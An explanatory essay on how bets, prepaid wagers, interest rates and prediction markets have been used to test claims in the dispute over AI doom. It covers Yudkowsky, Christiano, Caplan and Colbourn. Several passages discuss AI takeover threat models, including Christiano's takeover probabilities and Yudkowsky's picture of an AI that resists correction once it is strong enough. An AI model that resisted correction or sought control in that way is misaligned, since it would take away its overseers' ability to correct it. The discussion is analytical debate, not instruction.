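# Bets and near-term predictions in disputes over AI doom

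## What is in dispute and what a bet can show

"AI doom" means human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's future, caused by advanced AI that humans do not control. Some participants in the debate think doom is close to certain if developers keep building AI the way they do now. Critics answer that people this confident should be willing to bet on it, or at least make forecasts that others can check before any catastrophe.

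Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, hold the near-certain-doom view that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would almost surely kill everyone. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Paul Christiano is a gradualist, meaning he expects AI's abilities and economic effects to grow continuously up to and past human level. When Filan (2021) interviewed him, he was working at the Alignment Research Center on ways to keep future AI systems in line with human interests, and he had earlier run a similar team at OpenAI. The sceptics think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, or that the case for it is unsupported. They include Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, and Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize.

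### Four claims that people run together

The claim that AI will kill everyone usually combines four others: powerful AI will arrive soon; the "takeoff" from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level will be abrupt; such AI is very hard to make safe; and failing to make it safe means extinction. A person can accept some of these and reject the rest, as most of the people above do.

Sceptics of AI doom disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. Christiano's early 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Caplan's *AI Bet* estimated that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver, and likened enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. Barnett disagreed and bet Caplan that an AI could do well in his exams by early 2029. When OpenAI's GPT-4 later took the top mark in a new exam, Caplan called the result "the real deal"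 in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. That concession does not bear on whether AI would cause extinction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue about what would happen if superhuman AI were built, and their argument would stand even if that took another fifty years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most clearly about how abrupt AI takeoff will be. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky expects the whole transition to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Christiano states his expectation in terms of gross world product, the world's total yearly output, which now doubles about every 25 years (just under 3% growth a year). He expects it to complete a doubling in four years (about 19% growth a year) before it begins its first doubling in one year. He still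 gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for a sudden jump in ability is the human brain. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, yet only the second step led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a large improvement could remain available but unused for a long time. AI companies, he argues, select for usefulness at every stage and would make an easy tenfold improvement as soon as it was available. This reply weakens the analogy but doesn't show that AI will have no such jumps.

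The pace of takeoff matters because it affects how much warning people get. In a slow takeoff, governments and companies see the change coming and can test weaker systems first. In a fast one, someone has to develop safety methods in advance and hope they work.

Yudkowsky, replying to Caplan in 2016, compared making AI safe to launching a rocket, sending a probe to Neptune, and cryptography. A rocket launch creates stresses that break designs strong enough for a bridge, nobody can repair the probe once its antenna fails, and in cryptography an intelligent opponent searches for flaws. He and Soares have since made the point by distinguishing "before", when an AI is too weak to resist correction, from "after", when it could kill everyone if it tried. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before, but the ideas must work after, on the first attempt.

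Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, deny that any such line exists. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through the same middle ground, where people can notice faults and fix them. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, watched what went wrong and patched it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slow progress would not remove the danger, comparing AI to captive dragons that grow up slowly but still roast their keepers once they are mature. Barnett and colleagues fairly object that an analogy with imaginary animals is no evidence about machines. But their own evidence comes from systems too weak to put up much resistance, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that testing is possible at that stage.

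Christiano's view falls between theirs. He has said that he has very little idea how real a problem takeover will be, and he has little sympathy for confidence in either direction. He published estimates in 2023 that separate takeover from mass death, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces them. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

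| Christiano's estimates | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| – further on, by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

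Christiano's 46% covers more than doom, though people sometimes quote it as his probability of doom. It includes the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and another 15 points for futures that go permanently wrong in some other way. The takeover figure is closest to doom as the term is used in this debate. He has added that the 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build would be more like 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. He describes all these numbers as rough guesses that change from day to day.

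People also disagree about whether failure means extinction. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Christiano's figures suggest that around half of takeovers would leave most people alive. Barnett has put the chance of extinction from AI this century at below 20% if there is no global pause, and has contrasted this with the more than 80% he attributes to several people at MIRI. Christiano's 11% and Barnett's "below 20%" are estimates of slightly different events, but they do not obviously conflict. Caplan has listed hostile AI among several disasters he considers unlikely, and asked why anyone should lose sleep over that one in particular. Yudkowsky answered that he has a causal model in which AI destroys everything by default, and no such model for the others.

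### What a bet needs, and what it reveals

To settle a disagreement with a bet, two people need a resolvable claim, one that an agreed test can show to be true or false by a stated date. They must assign it clearly different probabilities, because otherwise no odds will attract both. Each must value the payment at the time it would arrive, which is awkward when one side expects everyone to be dead by then. They also need a judge or a source of data that both accept. Working out the exact wording, threshold, date and judge is called operationalization, and it often takes most of the effort.

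A single bet shows at most whether a bettor's probability is above or below a threshold set by the odds. *Betting odds* (2015) analyzes a bet in which the economist Brad DeLong gave the blogger Noah Smith odds of 50 to 1 on inflation going above 5%, so a $1 stake would win Smith $50. If *p* is Smith's probability of inflation going that high, he should expect to make money when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is greater than 1/51, or about 2%. Smith could therefore accept the bet with any probability from about 2% to 100%, and DeLong could offer it with any probability below about 2%. To narrow down Smith's probability, an observer would have to offer him bets at many different odds and see where he stopped accepting.

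Even then the observer could go wrong, because Smith also gave another commentator, Patrick Chovanec, 25 to 1 on the same event. Taken at face value, that bet puts Smith's probability below 1/26, or about 4%, and the two bets together seem to put it between 2% and 4%. With $1 at stake in each, however, high inflation would bring him $50 from DeLong and cost him $25 to Chovanec, while low inflation would leave him even, so he could not lose money whatever he believed.

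After a forecast resolves, the standard measure of how far trust should shift from one forecaster to the other is the likelihood ratio. This is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave it. Suppose Ann puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80% and Bob puts it at 40%. If it rains, the ratio is 2 in Ann's favour, and somebody who trusted them equally should now favour her two to one. This doubling of the odds is one bit of epistemic credit. If it stays dry, the ratio is 3 in Bob's favour, or about 1.6 bits, because he gave that outcome 60% and Ann gave it 20%.

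Christiano's 2022 post measured credit in bits. He had given an AI an 8% chance of success at a mathematics contest, and Yudkowsky had given it 16%. Yudkowsky would earn one bit if the AI succeeded, but Christiano would earn only an eighth of a bit if it failed, because both had thought failure likely (92% against 84%). Christiano granted that observers might reasonably update much less than this arithmetic implies, since neither man had thought about the question very carefully. The bits measure the accuracy of a forecast, which may be only loosely related to the theory that people care about.

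A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Two rival claims can both be falsifiable and still predict the same observations up to a given date, in which case nothing seen by then can favour either. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of unfalsifiability, but even if both sides' claims are falsifiable, they have no event in the next five years to bet on if they expect the same things to happen in that time.

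### Betting as a test of sincerity

Much of the pressure on AI pessimists to bet comes from a betting norm that economists had argued over on their blogs for years. A writer at Econlib (2013) said he got his attachment to the norm from Julian Simon, Robin Hanson and Caplan. Hanson is a direct link between these economists and the dispute over AI doom, since he debated AI takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008.

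Alex Tabarrok, a colleague of Caplan's, gave the norm its slogan in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). Forecaster Nate Silver had offered to bet one of his critics on that year's American presidential election, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted his blog, thought this improper. Tabarrok argued that the newspaper should require such bets, because people who do not know what they are talking about lose more on them, on average, and so a willingness to bet signals honest belief. He added that a bet need not make the forecaster a partisan. Silver's model implied odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, and at those odds he should have been content to let a coin toss decide which side he took.

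Tabarrok also argued, in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), that agreeing on terms forces people to be precise. This may be the more useful argument for a dispute about doom, because two people who try to write a bet and fail still learn something about where they disagree, or about how vague they had been.

Caplan has gone furthest in practice. He keeps a public list of his bets, and *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reported that he had won all 23 that had been resolved. In Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, he compares a single bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player may win by luck, and a long record to a ranking. But he wrote in Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021) that refusing to bet at all shows that deep down you know that you don't know what you are talking about.

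The main problem with the test is that people bet, and refuse to bet, for reasons other than belief. Smith's pair of inflation bets was arbitrage. Others bet as insurance. A reader commenting on *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* recalled that Stephen Hawking had bet against the existence of black holes so that he would have some consolation if his life's work turned out to be about something that didn't exist. Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, likens small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team. Tabarrok replies that bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily", since bettors have no way to offset the risk of most personal bets. That seems right about arbitrage, but it answers Cowen's point less well, because a well-off professional might risk $100 just to make a statement.

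Refusals to bet are no easier to interpret. *Accepting Betting* (2013) is by a writer who grew up as a Quaker and did not bet, although he found the "tax" argument strong. Cowen prefers to judge what people really think by whom they marry, how much they spend and how they use their time. By that standard, Yudkowsky, who has been arguing about superhuman AI since at least 2008, staked a great deal on his view long ago. That is good evidence of his sincerity but has no bearing on whether he is right.

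Readers of both blogs noticed that Caplan mostly bets on things staying as they are, and nobody knows how many offers he has turned down. One reader, who had worked at a hedge fund, warned that bets on the status quo bring small, steady gains until a single loss wipes them out. A long run of such wins is decent evidence of good judgement about ordinary alarms, but much weaker evidence about a disaster that could happen only once and would leave nobody to record the loss.

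## How a bet on the end of the world is paid

A pessimist cannot gain from an ordinary bet on human extinction. She has to pay if she is wrong, and if she is right, nobody is left to pay her and she is not there to spend the money. She should turn the bet down at any odds, however sure she is of doom, so her refusal is not evidence of what she believes.

A prepaid bet solves this by having the optimist, who expects the world to survive, pay the pessimist at the start. If the world still exists on an agreed date, the pessimist repays the money with a gain. As Caplan (2026) describes it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, a pessimist who is right gets extra money to spend in the last days.

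### What Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI that does not act as humans would want) ends the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky wrote the terms and Caplan published them.

Under the most important clause, the world has not ended if any humans who have not been uploaded to computers are still living on the surface of the Earth. Caplan then wins whatever else has happened, so the two men don't have to argue about how powerful AI has become or who is in charge. Yudkowsky wins only if no such humans remain and artificial general intelligence (AGI) outside human control is diverting most of the resources that humanity could have used across the cosmos to things of little human value. He explained that this "cosmic endowment" is what he cares about, and he guessed that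 Caplan cares about living people. In an ambiguous case, a third party would decide mainly by what had become of the endowment.

Caplan also wins if somebody who controls an AGI deliberately uses it to end the world, but not if somebody builds an AGI and simply turns it loose, which Yudkowsky said would not surprise him. The world counts as not ended if everyone still seems to be here and nobody definitely knows of any AGI-like event, even if we might be living in a simulation or an AI might be deceiving us. Caplan's heirs can collect if he dies, and Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt if the inheritance is worth more than $200.

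Some of these clauses could never change a payment. If a tyrant used AGI to kill everyone, Caplan would have won the bet but could not have collected. For the same reason, he said he would have happily bet at the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

The rule about living humans makes the bet easy to settle, but it excludes much of what people mean by doom. Yudkowsky would owe the $200 if an AI seized permanent control in 2028 but kept some people alive, or if an AI had become unstoppable by late 2029 but had not yet killed everyone. Christiano's guess that around half of takeovers would leave most people alive suggests that the rule excludes many such outcomes. The 2030 deadline also limits what the bet can show. Yudkowsky has called naming particular years a harmful mental habit, though he has conceded that his behaviour suggests a median date for AGI well before 2050. Survival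 until 2030 would be evidence against confident predictions of doom in the 2020s, but very little evidence against the claim that superhuman AI will kill everyone whenever somebody builds it.

### The break-even probability

A sum that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year. This is a real (after-inflation) return because the $200 rises with prices. Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without the deal. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still vastly more likely than doomsday.

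To see when a pessimist gains, let *p* be her probability that doom comes before the due date. Let *r* be her real discount rate, so that a dollar due in a year is worth 1/(1 + *r*) dollars to her now. She receives $100 today and repays $200 after 13 years with probability 1 − *p*. The expected repayment is worth 200(1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^13 today, and she gains if this is less than $100, which means

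*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2.

With no discounting, the pessimist must believe the probability of doom is above 50% for the bet to be worth taking. At a discount rate of 2% the threshold falls to about 35%, and at 5% it is about 6%. At 5.5% there is no threshold, and even a person who is certain that the world will survive should take the money. For the optimist, the bet is worth taking if his probability of doom is below the threshold, so if both parties discount at 2%, the bet could show at most that one puts the probability above 35% and the other puts it below.

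Even that assumes both bettors are motivated by money, and Yudkowsky said he was not. In a comment under Caplan's announcement, he wrote that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan had won all of his bets. Yudkowsky therefore asked, as a joke, to bet Caplan that AI would destroy the world, hoping that Caplan's winning streak would save it. The terms required Caplan to mention this motive when he announced the bet.

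Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance." He allowed that people might read something into his feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for. That hints at short timelines, but his acceptance of the bet does not imply an estimate of 35% or 50%. The stake was also tiny, and one reader complained that such sums, spread over so many years, could hardly signal sincerity.

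### Why an ordinary loan does the same job

In a comment on the same announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to pay back a mortgage either if the world ends. He accepted that it made sense as a way for two prominent people to go on record, but said that without the public debate it was just a loan.

This is a serious objection. Suppose a bank will lend Yudkowsky $100 for 13 years at a real rate of 3%. If the world ends, he repays neither the bank nor Caplan. If it survives, he owes the bank about $147 in today's money, whereas he would owe Caplan $200. He should therefore prefer the bank loan whether he puts the chance of doom at 1% or at 99%. If he can borrow only on a credit card, at a real rate of 15%, Caplan's terms are cheaper, and he should accept them even if he thinks doom is impossible. His choice depends on whether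 he can borrow elsewhere for less than Caplan's 5.5%, not on his probability of doom.

The $200 owed to Caplan rises with prices, so if inflation averaged 2.5%, it would come to about $276 after 13 years. A bank loan at an ordinary 6% would leave about $213 to pay, which is slightly more than $200 but less than the inflation-adjusted debt.

Raising the price of the bet does not make accepting it much better evidence of belief. If Caplan had asked for $1,000 in 2030, a pessimist who accepted would have been paying a real interest rate of about 19% a year, which would look like strong evidence. But that rate would also give her a stronger reason to borrow from a bank instead, so only someone who had run out of cheaper loans should accept. An observer would then have to work out how much of her decision came from her view of the future and how much from her poor credit.

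Long before the bet with Caplan, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had discussed a contract that Yudkowsky proposed for people who disagree about when some upheaval will make gold worthless. Someone who expected it in 2020 would receive an ounce of gold a year from 2010 until then, and repay two ounces a year for the next decade. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would show when people expected superhuman intelligence or some other apocalypse. Hanson replied that the prices would only reproduce interest rates, which mix people's beliefs about whether they will ever have to repay with their ordinary preference for having things sooner. The two are very hard to separate. Yudkowsky accepted this and added a note to his proposal saying that it would not work. *Betting on bad futures* makes the same point more briefly by advising people who think the world will end soon to borrow from people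 who think it won't.

When Caplan announced his 2026 bet, he wrote that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that doomers obviously would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is nearly certain of extinction within a few years and is still saving for retirement.

The challenge is weaker against more moderate pessimists. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 50% and borrows ten years' income has, by their own estimate, an even chance of starting the 2030s bankrupt. Extra spending also brings diminishing pleasure. For people who want the money for safety work, it loses its value once it is too late to change the outcome, which may be well before anyone dies. Most moderate pessimists should probably borrow a little more and save a little less than they otherwise would, and outsiders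 would find that hard to detect.

### Larger stakes and shorter dates

Greg Colbourn has since taken two prepaid bets on much harder terms than Yudkowsky's. Colbourn supports PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development. In 2024 he said that AGI was up to five years away and that the chance of doom once it arrived was about 90%. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had given mostly to AI safety but had come to prefer animal welfare, put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

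Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI. In return, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. The money will go to Grilo or an organisation of his choice, and he planned to name an animal charity. The wording is simpler than the 2017 bet's because it leaves out the cause of extinction. In 2026 Colbourn also accepted $250 from Caplan, on the same terms as Yudkowsky and with the same end date.

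| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if people survive (before inflation) | Date | Real yearly rate | Break-even probability of doom at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | 19% or more | about 40% |

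Caplan argued that pessimists should find his bet more attractive in 2026 than in 2017, because AI has developed much faster than most people expected. The probability of doom may have risen, but the bet also costs the pessimist more. Yudkowsky's debt doubles over 13 years, while Colbourn's doubles in less than four.

Colbourn's bets therefore seem to be much better evidence of his beliefs than Yudkowsky's were of his. Without discounting, Colbourn would expect to break even on the bet with Grilo if he thought extinction by the end of 2027 was exactly 50% likely. His median date was slightly later than that, so Grilo reckoned Colbourn should expect to lose a little.

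Several people told Colbourn that he had made a bad deal and should have borrowed the money. At 10% interest, he would have owed about €14,200 by January 2028. He replied that banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was small and irregular, regardless of his assets. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10%, but the rate might rise, and he could lose his collateral if the market fell. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived, and thought that €10,000 in 2024 would help PauseAI far more than €20,000 in 2028.

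His main reason was to show that he was serious. He thought another bet as small as Caplan and Yudkowsky's would have little effect, and he had publicly offered to bet up to $250,000. After nearly a year, one person had accepted, for about $30. He would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger entirely, but most of the people who came forward after the deal with Grilo belonged to the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

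Some readers disliked the bet because they thought bets become a worse guide to people's beliefs if bettors accept an average loss in exchange for publicity. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, given the returns he hoped for on his investments. Both could be right, since an outsider cannot tell how much of his willingness to bet came from his probability of doom and how much from the value he put on publicity.

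The publicity also hurts the pessimist in the long run, because everyone can see that he lost if people are alive on the due date, but nobody will be around to give him credit if he was right. He is in effect trading later credibility for attention now, which makes sense if he believes the next few years will decide the outcome.

### Default, collateral and locked-up money

The optimist in a prepaid bet pays first and then has to trust the pessimist to repay years later. One reader of Caplan's 2017 announcement of his bet with Yudkowsky thought its value depended mostly on whether they or their estates would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle. Another suspected that the risk of Yudkowsky not repaying was connected to his devotion to the cause.

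That suspicion points to a problem with all these bets, because a sincere pessimist makes a bad debtor. If she is sure she will be dead by 2028, she has no reason to keep any money for then. If she thinks money could help prevent extinction, she may even feel she ought to spend it all on that and deal with her creditor later. Colbourn rejected this attitude, saying that only an immoral person would plan to default and that people damaging the common good for short-term gain had created the danger in the first place.

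Grilo estimated the risk. He expected global stocks to return about 5% a year after inflation, so his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 by the due date. He would therefore break even if he received 60% of the promised €20,000 on average, which meant the chances of extinction and default could add up to 40%. From what he knew of Colbourn, he expected to receive about 90% of the benefit.

Others who wanted to bet against Colbourn asked for collateral. He offered a house in Manchester, but had heard that a contract pledging it would probably be unenforceable. An escrow agent could hold the money until the bet was settled, but the agent would have to be trustworthy and the money could not be used in the meantime. A smart contract, a program that releases cryptocurrency automatically, would need a deposit far larger than the debt in case the currency lost value. Colbourn said he would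 rather stake his reputation, which he valued more than the sums involved, though he could not expect strangers to take his word for it.

Even if the collateral can be arranged, it may remove the pessimist's reason to bet. Suppose she receives €10,000 and locks away €20,000 to guarantee repayment. She now has €10,000 less to spend before the end than if she had never bet, and if she is right, she will never get the locked money back. Yudkowsky raised this problem with Colbourn online, and a reader who agreed with him concluded that locking up the repayment leaves no obvious financial gain. A campaigner in this position would do better to donate €10,000 of her own money immediately.

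Colbourn answered that he put his chance of surviving another five years at about 50%, so he already meant to keep about half of his wealth for the long term and would lose little by locking up part of it. That reasoning doesn't work for somebody who puts the chance of doom at 95%, who would want to keep very little for later. Prepaid bets with collateral therefore suit moderate pessimists best. The people most certain of doom, whom critics most want to challenge, gain nothing from such a bet and are hard to trust to repay without collateral.

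### Bets that pay out among survivors

A reader commenting on Caplan's announcement reported an older bet with Yudkowsky that avoids much of this trouble. The reader said he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would pay him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. The comment is the only evidence for the bet.

The 2017 bet is about whether AI will kill everyone by a certain date. The 2008 bet has no date, and it comes close to the central claim of the near-certain-doom view, that humans would not survive unaligned superhuman AI. Ignoring discounting, Yudkowsky expects to gain from the 2008 bet if he thinks there is less than a 1% chance that unaligned superhuman AI arrives and humans survive it. If he gave such AI a 50% chance of ever arriving, he would have to put the chance of surviving it below 2%. If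 the payment were 30 years away and he discounted at 2% a year, these thresholds would rise to about 1.8% and 3.6%.

A bank loan is no substitute for this bet, because Yudkowsky would have to repay a bank in every future where people survive, including those in which nobody builds superintelligence. At odds of 100 to 1, his acceptance would be real evidence of an extreme view, even though only $10 changed hands. But the terms have two weaknesses. The reader considered it quite certain that any future AI would be unaligned, and somebody who disagreed could argue that a superintelligence that did not destroy the world must have been aligned. It is also unclear whether $1,000 would matter to anyone by then.

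Some people have suggested that pessimists should bet on government policy for a similar reason. A pessimist could bet $100 at long odds that the United States will halt construction of AI data centres before 2030. If it does, she wins money and expects to live longer to use it. If it doesn't, she loses money that she did not expect to enjoy for long. She can also find opponents easily, because they do not need an opinion about doom.

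Critics replied that her stake gives other people a reason to oppose the policy and ties up money that she could have spent supporting it. Money may also be worth most to her when a law passes or fails narrowly, because more campaigning could still make a difference, and this makes it hard to know which side of the bet to take. The deeper limitation is that her winnings would depend on politics, so she could be right about AI and still lose the bet because she misjudged Congress.

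### Interest rates as everyone's bet

If every loan is partly a bet on survival, interest rates should partly reflect how likely lenders and borrowers think doom is. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued from this idea that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they thought it would go well or badly.

If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow against their future income. If they expect it to kill them, saving is pointless. As Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains, they would rather spend what they have now, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates to persuade them to lend. A standard approximation in economics makes this more exact:

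real interest rate ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

Here *ρ* is people's ordinary impatience, *δ* is the yearly probability of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is about 6.7% a year and would add nearly seven percentage points to the interest rate. With *θ* at 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add 16 points.

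Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They suggested that markets may be right, in which case transformative AI is unlikely for several decades, or that markets may be badly underestimating how soon it will come. The argument relies on the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what is known because anyone who knows better can profit by trading.

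Critics doubt that anyone could profit from correctly predicting transformative AI. A trader who knows that a company's shares are too cheap can buy them and enjoy the gain when the price rises, but a trader who knows that doom is coming will be dead before her gain arrives. If AI instead makes everyone very rich, she will hardly notice the gain. Her best response is to spend more of her own money now, but no single person can spend enough to move the interest rate. A comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original argument, adds that no financial firm will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Another commenter, on *AGI and the EMH*, doubts that bond traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind.

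These replies seriously weaken the claim that investors have considered the matter and rejected it, but they do less to weaken the simpler observation that people with a great deal of money were not behaving as if the world was about to change completely.

Economists also disagree about which way interest rates should move. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which people differ in what they own. In the model, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes how this might happen: AI shifts wealth towards households that hold risky assets, and the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

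Andrews and Farboodi also measured how yields on US government bonds changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at the current price. Yields on long-term bonds fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier.

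This is the opposite of what the simple argument predicts. In the paper's basic model, the average release corresponds to a drop of about 0.05 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or about 0.1 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, which could be extinction or an economy with no scarcity, since money would lose its value in both. Read literally, the result means that investors responded to faster AI progress by worrying less about doom or hoping less for abundance. That seems odd, and the paper discusses several alternatives. For example, wealthy households with high saving rates may gain most from AI and buy more bonds, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The paper says its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

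*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that bond yields fell around the release of models that companies keep to themselves and rose around the release of models that anyone can download, so an average over all releases would hide part of the reaction. Bond markets do seem to respond to AI, but nobody can yet translate their movements into a probability of doom. Even a large rise in interest rates would not vindicate Yudkowsky, because expectations of an economic boom would produce the same rise.

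### Trading on doom

Tyler Cowen presented the argument by Chow and colleagues in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). He has challenged pessimists to back their predictions with their own money. If they really foresee a catastrophe that everyone else has missed, they should be able to trade on it.

The obvious trade is to sell shares short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. This pays only if prices fall while there is still time to use the money. If takeoff is as fast as Yudkowsky expects, AI companies might keep gaining value until shortly before the end, and anyone who bet against them would go broke first. Another reply is that plenty of people feared nuclear war without making extreme financial decisions, and it would be strange to call them hypocrites.

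Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* describes products a bank might invent for pessimists with a few million dollars. One is an "AI Collapse Linked Note", and another is a bundle of risks sold in layers, with the misuse of AI at the bottom, biological disasters in the middle and the collapse of society at the top. The lower layers could pay out, because a disaster that kills thousands leaves banks, courts and customers in place. A buyer of the top layer would have to count on the bank surviving the collapse of society.

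Prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if a stated event occurs, show the same difficulty most clearly. A share that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2030 is worth nothing even to a trader who thinks extinction is 30% likely, because she could never spend the dollar. She should also be willing to pay a dollar, minus some interest, for a share that pays $1 if humanity survives, because cash in the bank would be equally useless to her if everyone died. Traders who put extinction at 1% should pay the same prices, so the market points towards survival whatever its traders believe.

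Andrews and Farboodi show more generally that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on beliefs about futures in which the payment has some value. If money is worthless after extinction, the probability of extinction cancels out of the ratio. An extinction share may still trade at a few cents, because traders would have to tie up money for years to earn a tiny profit by correcting the price. Neither that price nor a price of zero would measure how much anyone fears extinction.

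Play money changes the incentives a little. The creator of a Manifold market due to close in 2030 told traders that the prospect of extinction distorted its price less than they might think. At the time, the site gave users automatic interest-free loans on their bets, so people who were sure the world would end before 2030 could bet as freely as everyone else and never have to repay. The creator added that the market would probably not resolve if everyone died.

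## The search for a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

The search began on 14 September 2021, when Yudkowsky wrote a long and scathing commentary in a group chat on Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), which had argued that takeoff would probably be gradual. Christiano joined him that evening. He opened by saying that predictions drawn from Yudkowsky's views would have been mostly wrong about 2015 to 2020, and that he would happily put bets about 2025 on the record so that everyone could see later who had been right. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) released the transcript that November. The two held a second conversation a week after the first, with help from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky released that conversation too.

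Christiano offered to bet on almost anything and let Yudkowsky pick the question. In the two conversations, they discussed more than a dozen proposals but didn't agree on terms for any of them.

### What each man expected

Christiano expects GWP to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He thinks somebody will build a slightly weaker AI before anybody builds an overwhelmingly powerful one, and that the weaker AI will already be very valuable. He argues in his essay that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody else could have raised half as much, trained an AI that would transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

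He reasoned the same way about AI research. At some point, he expected, AI would double the speed of the whole field, delays and bottlenecks included. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. AI would then overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and he saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. Intervals that keep halving add up to only a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months), so even Christiano's slow takeoff ends very quickly. It is slow in that years of obvious and profitable progress come first. By then he expected Google to be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research and the world to be spending trillions. He estimated that all AI research in 2021 cost roughly $10 billion a year.

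Yudkowsky said that in his main scenario growth stays at about 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He expects output to stay on trend because it is the sum of many activities, each with its own bottlenecks, so a breakthrough in one hardly changes the total. He also thinks law and bureaucracy would keep most early AI from adding much to output. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but the company then waits years for permission to sell it. A car that can handle 99% of road situations is worth almost nothing, although it would be worth a lot if somebody were allowed to build a city around it. On this view, AI has little effect on world output until one system can bypass the human economy entirely.

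Christiano and Cotra replied that they expected explosive growth to start with chips, data centres, factories, solar panels and shipping, which face fewer rules than houses or hospitals. Christiano also thought it unlikely that every country would refuse it. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world rejects open borders without coordinating. But he conceded that if chip production quadrupled, with AI used at every step, that would be much closer to his picture of a takeoff than general economic growth was.

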